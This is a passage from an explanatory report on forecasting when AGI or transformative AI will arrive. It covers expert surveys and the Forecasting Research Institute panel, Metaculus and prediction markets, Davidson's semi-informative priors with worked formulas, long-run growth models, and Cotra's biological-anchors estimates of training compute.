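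Tournaments usually reward accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. Under the common quadratic rule, a forecaster who states the probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Someone who privately believes that the probability is q therefore expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

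Forecasters cannot change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p equals q, so their best strategy is to report the probability they actually believe.

The rule works only if somebody eventually applies it. A participant who was 40 during the tournament would be 118 in 2100, and a promise to pay their heirs gives them little incentive to think harder today. Forecasters also lack the feedback that lets them learn from their errors on questions about next year's elections. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

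Some tournament organisers use reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future. They ask forecasters to predict the answers of another group of careful forecasters, and reward them for getting close. Those answers are available within months, so the organisers can pay forecasters without waiting for the question to resolve. If forecasters expect the other group to reason well from the same evidence, their best strategy is to reason well themselves. People who do well under reciprocal scoring also tend to do well on ordinary short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are also more accurate on long-range ones.

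Reciprocal scoring works poorly when a forecaster expects the others to be wrong. Suppose someone believes AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 but expects the other group's median to be 20%. That person earns the reward by answering 20%. The organisers can also ask for the private belief, but the reward does not depend on it. The method therefore encourages people to take account of widely shared evidence but is bad at bringing out unusual insights. This matters for AI because its progress has surprised most forecasters.

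### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in the results can't come merely from a new sample. When the panel's first report was launched in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as the AI Impacts survey takes, and wrote explanations for their forecasts.

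The panel's forecasts can be used to test whether working in AI makes people expect more progress from it. The institute compared the four groups of experts on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Computer scientists and industry staff were not systematically more optimistic than economists. This is better evidence than the AI Impacts surveys provide, but an economist who agrees to answer monthly questions about AI is probably not typical, and most of those questions covered the period only to 2030 or 2040.

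Forecasts differed far more between individuals than between professions. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the total variation in the forecasts came from differences between people, and 49% came from the uncertainty people expressed within their own forecasts.

The panel's most quoted early result also became its most disputed. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI up to the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. It then announced the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave it of happening. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the difference, and the blogger titotal worked out why it matters.

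A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. An example adapted from titotal shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose that a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The average expected vote is

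0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

The panel's scoring penalises squared errors, so the best answer to the institute's question is 35%. If it penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Neither answer is the panelist's probability of rapid progress, which is 23%.

Very few people would do this calculation in the middle of a survey, especially when the question was three and a half pages long. One respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question. Some panelists probably gave the probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, and nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer.

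The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design on the grounds that a vote in 2030 gives the institute something to score, whereas people may never agree on which scenario happened. He argued that asking about the panel also separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from his knowledge of what his colleagues think. Karger added that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so one question changes little. titotal accepted this last point and proposed asking for the plain probability first and the scoreable question afterwards, which would remove the ambiguity by adding one line to the survey.

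Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option. The institute replied that it had asked only for the best match, so "slow" includes everything below the description. That reading is fair, but the label "slow" could still lead respondents to treat the scenario as the least that will happen.

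### The panel's forecast of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question had two parts. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expect this if it happens at all. To qualify, an AI system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

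- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the institute's summary gives another definition, under which AI must exceed "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition sets a higher standard of performance, but it has no cost limit and does not require success in every occupation. Panelists more likely saw the longer version, because it contains the exact thresholds and explains how the panel's opinion settles the question.

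The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecasts were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance | Implied hazard rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% a year |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% a year |
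| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% a year |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% a year |

(The first hazard rate is counted from the end of 2026.)

These overall figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately. The panelist with the median probability for the century may not be the one with the median year, and multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. In a hypothetical panel of three, Anna gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30% chance of arriving by 2050. Ben gives 80% and 90%, and Carla 40% and 50%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances for AGI by 2050 are 28.5%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 28.5%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

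The AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but here panelists gave a true probability that a majority would agree. Asking about the majority's opinion should distort the answers only modestly. If a panelist thinks the majority has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not AGI arrives, a belief of 80% becomes an answer of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, and a belief of 23% becomes 28%. Doubts about the panel's judgement therefore pull high probabilities down and low ones up, and the experts' real confidence in AGI this century may be slightly above 80%. The vote may never be held, since the institute planned at the launch to run the panel for three years.

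Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance as the experts and a slightly earlier median year, 2047. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047, whereas superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 20.5% by 2050. The experts' 40% by 2050 is close to their 45.5% in 2022, although the newer definition is probably stricter than Bostrom's opinion would be. The comparison is loose because both the people and the questions changed. Still, the two groups remained far apart after months of argument in 2022 and gave nearly the same answer by 2026, which suggests that progress in AI persuaded the superforecasters after the experts' arguments had failed to.

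The same survey included a more direct question about transformation, in which panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 is an event like the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, for a total of 35%, while superforecasters gave the two levels a combined 31.5%. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both this survey and the first one nine months earlier, both groups had raised their estimates, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

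Of all the panel's questions, this one comes closest to transformative AI in Karnofsky's short sense. Oddly, experts give it a 35% chance by 2040, while their figures for AGI come to about 20% by 2039. One explanation is that AI could transform the world before it outperforms professionals in every occupation. Another is that the institute reported averages for the scale and medians for AGI, and a confident minority can raise an average considerably without moving a median. The institute has also listed the printing press as a level 9 technology, which is a lower standard than the Industrial Revolution. The 35% is probably somewhat too high for transformative AI, but correcting for these differences seems unlikely to make it very small.

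Forecasters are more cautious about economic growth than about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2100, but a 75% chance of AGI. The median expert gave 19% and 85%. In the panel's tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, forecasters considered what would follow if AI progress up to 2030 were rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in that case, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. An economy growing at 5% a year doubles in 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Many people would call that transformative, but it is far below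 the explosive growth that some writers expect from AGI.

The tenth survey is the latest that the Forecasting Research Institute has summarised. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth, which dealt mainly with disasters and misuse. Neither summary updates the AGI dates, so the April and May forecasts remain the panel's view.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

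Metaculus is an open forecasting platform with more than 24,000 questions. Anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, so its forecasts can reflect news within hours. But its forecasters are self-selected, and those who answer AGI questions probably take AGI more seriously than most people do.

Two long-running Metaculus questions attract most of the attention. On the harder one, forecasters predict when a single system will pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of expert knowledge and programming. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, also includes a Turing test but otherwise requires only a good score on a school mathematics exam, correct answers to puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and success at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Neither question requires AI to do anyone's job or change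 the economy.

In October 2022, the median dates were 2040 for the harder question and 2028 for the easier one, according to Hadshar. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) put the Metaculus forecast in early 2026 at a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. TechBullion is not a careful source, since it misdates the main result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the figure it gives fits with Metaculus's own list of AGI questions. On 26 July 2026, that list showed October 2032 for the harder question and August 2028 for the easier one, with between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on each.

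The shift towards earlier dates has slowed since 2022, although TechBullion calls it "accelerating". By its own account, the median in 2020 was about 50 years away. It then moved some thirty years earlier in the two years to October 2022, and only seven or eight years earlier in the nearly four years since. The date for weakly general AI has barely moved since 2022, despite enormous progress. This may be partly because somebody still has to run the exact tests that the question lists. Forecasters who think AI has the ability could still give a later date if they doubt that anyone will run those tests soon.

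On prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, and the price of a contract is roughly the market's probability. TechBullion reports that, as of January 2026, traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, while those on Polymarket gave AGI a 9% chance by 2027. The Kalshi price is higher than the Metaculus forecast of 25% by 2029 would suggest, even though Kalshi's question covers only OpenAI and Metaculus's covers every developer. Kalshi and Metaculus must define AGI differently, and a company's announcement might satisfy one definition years before any system satisfies the other.

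For distant dates, market prices become unreliable estimates of probability, even when everyone agrees on the definition of AGI. A contract might pay a dollar at the end of 2050 if AGI has arrived by then. If savings accounts pay 4% a year, a dollar in 24 years is worth 39 cents today. A trader who believes the chance is 40% should therefore pay no more than about 16 cents, which could be misread as a 16% probability.

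Pricing errors in such a market also last. If the price is 10 cents and a well-informed trader is sure that AGI won't arrive by 2050, she can bet against it by paying 90 cents now and collecting a dollar in 24 years, a return of 0.4% a year. A savings account pays far more, so she leaves the error alone. Some markets reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes, but bets on AGI have another problem. If AGI makes everyone rich, the winnings will hardly matter, and if it causes a disaster, nobody may be left to collect them. Traders therefore have less reason to bet on AGI arriving than their beliefs would suggest.

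## Base rates from the history of technology and economic growth

A base-rate forecast starts from how often comparable efforts have succeeded, whereas surveys, tournaments and markets collect the opinions of people who have watched recent AI. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, made such a forecast for AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI research as a field. Since then, this person has heard only how many researchers the field has, how much computing power they use, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign to AGI.

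He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. A "prior" is a probability that someone holds before considering further evidence. His is "semi-informative" because it uses a little knowledge about research projects in general and almost none about AI.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed that at the outset every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

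(s + 1) / (n + 2)

It is as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure before we started counting.

Each year of AGI research since 1956 counts as a failed trial. There had been 64 by the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021, a 1/67 chance in 2022 if 2021 passes without it, and so on. The cumulative probability is 20% by 2036 and 55% by 2100.

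Davidson rejects this calculation because it implies that in 1956, before any trials, AGI had a 1/2 chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. This high starting probability also inflates the later figures, since under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. Someone who reasoned this way about a month-old building would expect it to last about another month, even though most buildings stand for decades.

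He also objects that the result depends on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years of research would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. This is a serious fault in a forecast made in 1956, but it hardly matters now, since using monthly trials from 1956 onward changes the 55% estimate for 2100 by less than half a percentage point.

### The four inputs

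Davidson's framework keeps the idea of repeated trials and lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's calculation had fixed:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard the project looked before anyone began.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures wear down that initial view. A small number means that the forecaster was unsure of f and changes it quickly.
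- The start of the regime is the date from which failures count.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, a certain amount of research or a certain increase in computing power.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the special case with f = 1/2 and v = 1.

With one virtual success, the chance over a longer period has a simple form. The next year fails with probability (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n), and the year after that with probability (1/f + n) / (1/f + n + 1). When we multiply m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance that all m years fail is therefore (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n + m − 1), and the chance of at least one success is

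P = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020, AGI research had gone n = 64 years without success, and m = 80 years remained until the end of 2100. Laplace's first-year probability of f = 1/2 gives an 80/145, or 55%, chance of AGI by 2100, while Davidson's preferred f = 1/300 gives 80/443, or 18%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, n rises to 70 and m falls to 74, and the chances become 74/145 (51%) and 74/443 (17%).

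| First-trial probability | By 2036, from 2020 | By 2100, from 2020 | By 2100, from 2026 | By 2126, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% | 51% | 58% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 41% | 38% | 46% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 6% | 9% |

Decades of failure may lower the forecast only slightly. With f = 1/300, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected the project to take centuries would not be surprised that it has taken more than six decades. A very low forecast therefore has to come from a low f or from evidence outside the framework.

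The number of virtual successes matters more over a century than over a decade. Suppose f is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. The yearly chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with 0.1, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson considers the fall to 1/600 too large and the fall to 1/105 too small, and he favours values between 0.5 and 1. The choice within that range makes little difference to the chance by 2036, but with f = 1/100, using 0.5 instead of 1 cuts the chance by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

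An earlier start date lowers the estimate only modestly if each year is weighted by the technological progress made in it. People have always tried to save themselves work, so a sceptic could begin counting in 5000 BC, which gives about 7,000 failures and a chance of only 0.2% by 2036. But this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. Under Davidson's weighting, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to only 139 modern years. Adding these to the count, with f = 1/300, lowers the chance by 2100 from 18% to 14%.

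### How the reference classes fix the first-trial probability

Davidson bases f on four reference classes, groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field is openly trying to build. In 1930, for example, physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, but by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. Nobody had managed controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, but people landed on the Moon in 1969. He lists 11 achievements of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years.

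He picked these cases because they succeeded, so 75 years is too short for a typical project. To allow for this, he cautiously gives a field only a 25% chance of reaching such a goal in its first hundred years. Putting n = 0, m = 100 and P = 25% into the formula gives f of about 1/300. If he instead assumes a 50% chance in fifty years, f is about 1/50. According to Open Philanthropy's shorter account of the work, he favours a minimum of 5% for the first fifty years, which gives f of about 1/1000.

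Another class consists of technological developments that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two, farming and the Industrial Revolution. Technology barely changed in most of the ten thousand years that span them, so rather than use the simple average of 1/5000 a year, he assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives a chance between 1/40 and 1/130 for 1957. AGI is only one possible cause of such a transition, so its own chance should be lower, and he sets the limit for f at about 1/100.

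This reference class is the most closely connected to transformative AI because it concerns the size of the change rather than the goal of a research field. If the yearly chance were 1/130 throughout the coming century, the chance of at least one transition on this scale would be about 54%, whatever technology caused it. But the estimate is based on two events, and counting only the Industrial Revolution would halve the yearly chance.

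Davidson uses a third reference class to check the method. Scientific fields pursue many ambitious goals at once, and if every one of them had a high f, the framework would predict far more transformative inventions than anyone expects. He assumes that ten such projects were under way in 2020 and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will succeed within ten years, which keeps f below about 1/100. He gives this limit little weight because both numbers are guesses.

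The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year. Setting f = 1/170 gives AGI about a 25% chance by 2100. AGI may need the kind of deep insight that settles a conjecture, but Davidson doubts that developing AGI is much like settling a conjecture and considers conjectures the least informative reference class.

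He combines the four by judgement and estimates that f is between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a popular explanation of the framework, mistakenly gives the best guess as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from his estimate. Using 4% as f would raise the chance of AGI by 2100 from 18% to 48%.

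### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year treats AI as a field of ordinary size and growth, whereas AI research has grown unusually fast. To allow for this, Davidson uses a standard equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make researchers more productive, and negative if they make the remaining ideas harder to find. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate, which implies that φ is less than 1.

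Solving the equation shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total research done so far. If φ is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2, and 1% more research always improves technology by about 2%. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1% increase in total research then has a constant chance of producing AGI too, so it can serve as a trial.

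In Open Philanthropy's simplified account, 4% growth in the number of researchers counts as one trial, because research fields typically grow by about 4% a year. AI papers had been increasing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as 2.75 trials. Counting trials this way doubles Davidson's central estimate for 2036, from 4% to 8%.

The increase nearly disappears over the century. One of his projections assumes that the field grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% after that, which gives 176 failed trials before 2021 and 108 more trials by 2100. With f = 1/300, the formula gives 108/583, or about 19%, compared with 18% when each trial is one year. Fast growth adds trials in the near future, but it also means the field has already failed many more times.

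To account for computing power, Davidson had to estimate how much extra computation is worth a given increase in research. An OpenAI analysis had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. The computation needed therefore halved about five and a half times while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. On this basis, Davidson treats a 20% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system as one trial, equal to 4% more researchers. He also tries values of f, the probability of success on the first trial, based on how much computation a human brain or the whole of evolution has used. Because computation was growing so quickly, his central estimate of the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2036 rises to 15%.

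### AGI might be impossible

All the versions so far imply that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Davidson also gives some weight to the possibility that it never can, and lets that weight grow with each failure. Suppose that someone in 1956 gives impossibility 20% and otherwise uses f = 1/300. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 straight failures is 299/363, or 82%, and if it is impossible, the chance is 100%. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on impossibility at the end of 2020 is

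0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) = 23%

The chance of AGI by 2100 falls from 18% to 77% × 18%, or about 14%.

The same step drastically changes the result of Laplace's rule. With f = 1/2, the rule gives only a 1/65 chance of failing 64 times in a row, so the failures raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 20% to 94%. The chance of AGI by 2100 drops from 55% to about 3%. People who use Laplace's rule to argue that AGI is likely this century are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that AGI is certain to be possible.

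Davidson's final estimates are weighted averages across many versions of the framework. He gives each version an initial weight, then reduces the weights of those under which AGI before 2021 was most probable.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on counting years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on counting research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
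| Weight on counting computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Most versions of the high estimate also count failures only from about 2000, on the view that nobody could have built AGI before computers approached the power of a brain. According to Epoch AI, the central estimate puts the chance of AGI at about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050. So nearly a third of the chance for the century falls in the 2020s, when Davidson expected computing power to grow fastest, and most of that decade has now passed.

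### Objections to the framework

Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so it is hard to see what a 1/300 chance for that year means. But f can instead be set by judging the chance of success over a longer period, such as 25% in the first hundred years. With one virtual success, 1/f is also roughly the number of years within which a forecaster in 1956 would have given even odds of success, and that number is much easier to think about.

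The unrealistic estimates for the early years could still distort the later ones. Davidson tested this with models in which researchers must complete several independent parts before they have AGI, which makes success in the first years almost impossible. He kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at 25%, so some of the probability removed from the early years moved to the present. Requiring two parts raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%.

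These models include no assumption about how many parts of the problem remain unsolved, and adding one changes the result. If three independent parts remain unsolved after 64 years, and Laplace's rule applies to each, the chance that researchers solve all three by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single part. By 2120, the chances are 22% and 61%. This is a good argument against confident short-term forecasts, but only if the parts are independent. In practice, the same advance often helps with several problems at once.

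A more damaging objection is that the choice of reference class largely decides the answer. Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would give a far lower f. He replies that these differ from AGI in ways the inputs can represent. People started trying to turn lead into gold much earlier, few work on it today, and there was more initial reason to doubt that it was possible, whereas the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist.

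This reply deals with alchemy, but more sensible classes can still give very different probabilities. Davidson says that one could reasonably differ from his values of f by at least a factor of three in either direction. Varying f that much around 1/300 gives a probability of 8% to 33% by 2100. Only the mathematical conjectures come from a systematic count, and they are the class he trusts least. He proposed checking whether the method gives accurate probabilities for technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, but he had not done so. Using several classes makes his estimate less dependent on the peculiarities of any one of them, and his wide range fairly reflects what they support.

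The framework also ignores what AI can do. Davidson thought this made his short-term estimates too high, because the systems of 2020 were clearly far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Since then, the omission has begun to make the estimates too low. At the end of 2026, the person in isolation will know nothing about ChatGPT or anything since, only that six more years have passed without AGI. That person will therefore lower the estimate for 2100 from 18% to 17%.

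Davidson treats the prior as a starting point, to which the forecaster should add other evidence, including models that use current AI progress. Bayes' theorem shows how strong that evidence would have to be to support a higher forecast. A prior of 17% means odds of about 1 to 5, and the 80% that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives to AGI before 2100 means odds of 4 to 1. To move from the prior to the panel's figure, the progress of recent years must be about twenty times as likely in a world where AGI arrives this century as in one where it doesn't. If it is only three times as likely, the probability should rise to about 38%. The comparison is rough because the definitions of AGI differ, but it gives people who accept the prior and reject the panel's figure a specific number to dispute.

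### The argument from long-run economic growth

Davidson counts two transitions and treats them as rare, separate events. Some economists see them as parts of one long acceleration, in which case another jump would continue the pattern. Davidson cites models by Ronald Lee (1988), Michael Kremer (1993) and David Roodman (2020) that extrapolate from past world output and predict a significant rise in the growth rate this century.

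The models rely on a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output allowed more people to survive, who then had more ideas. Jones's equation can show why this speeds up. Suppose that everyone contributes ideas, so that L is the whole population, and that the population depends on technology as L = b × A^k, where b and k are constants. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

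(dA/dt) / A = δ × b × A^(k + φ − 1)

If k + φ is greater than 1, growth gets faster as technology improves. With k = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, for instance, the growth rate is proportional to A, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. The total never exceeds 2,000 years, no matter how many doublings follow, so the model reaches infinity at a definite date.

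Roodman fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates of world output over about 12,000 years, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. The date shows how extreme growth would become if the feedback that accelerated past growth still operated at full strength. It is not a literal forecast, because output cannot become infinite.

The main objection is that higher output no longer produces more people, because families began to have fewer children as countries became rich. Davidson notes that income per person in the United States has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which is hard to reconcile with continuous acceleration. Jones's equation explains this steadiness. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate g, technology eventually grows at g / (1 − φ), so with φ = 0.5, 1% more researchers each year leads to 2% annual growth in technology.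 The United Nations expects the world's population to stop growing by about 2100. The number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, and once it levels off, the equation predicts that technological growth will slow.

Another problem is that the world output figures for most of the 12,000 years are reconstructions. The acceleration over the whole period is too large to be an error, but its exact shape is much less certain, and any projected date depends on that shape.

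AI could restore the loop without any increase in births. If machines can do the work of researchers, higher output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas and still higher output. In a separate report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson concluded that explosive growth is plausible this century if AI can replace human workers across the economy. He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years.

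Economists who doubt this cite bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes 90% of all work instant and free, while the other 10% takes as long as before and remains essential. Output can then rise at most tenfold. Spread over thirty years, that is about 8% growth a year, which is far above anything rich countries have experienced but far below 30%. The limit disappears if machines eventually take over the remaining tenth, but AGI in Davidson's sense covers only cognitive tasks. Laboratory experiments, construction and mining would also need capable robots, and some of this work takes time no matter how intelligent the AI planning it is.

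The growth argument is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. The historical trend points to explosive growth only if something replaces population growth in the feedback loop, and AI is the leading candidate, so using the trend to predict AI comes close to assuming the conclusion. The argument is more useful against people who dismiss transformative AI because they think growth has always been about 2% a year. That rate is only a few generations old, and economies ten thousand years ago grew so slowly that 2% would have seemed just as absurd then.

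## Models based on computing power and capability trends

The isolated forecaster in Davidson's thought experiment knows how much computing power AI researchers use, but not how much AGI would take. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI), a 2020 draft by Davidson's Open Philanthropy colleague Ajeya Cotra, tried to estimate that amount by comparing AI training with the human brain and the processes that produced it. Sarma and colleagues call it the most influential model of its kind.

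The model gives the probability that, by a given year, an AI project could afford to train a system that would transform the world if people ran many copies of it. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan that by such a transformation she means a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth, enough to double the economy every two and a half years. However, her model does not calculate AI's effect on growth. It assumes that transformative AI arrives in the year the training becomes affordable, so it leaves out delays in deployment and every obstacle except computing power.

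### How much computation training might take

The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and Cotra counts each firing as one to ten arithmetic operations (FLOP). Her central estimate for the brain is therefore 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumes a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. Cameras, for instance, are larger than eyes and capture less detail.

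Running such a model would cost far less than training it. For three of her six anchors, she calculates the training compute as

C = F × H × N

F is the computation per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. N is the number of such trials, or data points, which rises with the model's number of adjustable parameters.

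Cotra is least sure about the horizon length. A language model gets feedback on every word, a StarCraft player may have to finish a ten-minute game first, and in natural selection feedback comes only once an animal has reproduced or failed to. Transformative work such as scientific research can take months, but training might not need trials that long. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a model trained to write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay by repeating that step. He adds that the technical reviewers disputed this part of Cotra's model more than any other.

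Cotra therefore uses three ranges of horizon. In the middle range, the typical horizon is almost nine hours, or about 3 × 10^4 seconds. Her median implies roughly 10^14 data points, so the training compute is

10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

The genome anchor uses the same method, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The last two anchors count biological computation directly instead of using the formula. By the age of 32, a brain has run for a billion seconds and done 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by a thousand, since AI needs much more experience than people do. AlphaStar, a StarCraft program, for example, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. For evolution, she assumes that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds.

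| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with few parameters, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
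| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first nerve cells | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these suffices | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. The lifetime median is ten times higher than the calculated value because Cotra adjusted it for training runs that had already been done. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. Cotra reasons that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it. She therefore rules out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those up to 10^27 FLOP.

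The weights are her own judgement, and she told Filan that most of the criticism she had received was about them. Weighting the anchors equally produced a similar median date but considerably changed the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years.

She gives only 10% to "none of these" because the evolution anchor already assumes so much computation. Training AlphaStar took less computation than the world's animals performed in a single second of evolution, yet AlphaStar can do much more than the first jellyfish could. She thinks 25% would also be defensible, but does not see how anyone would defend 50%.

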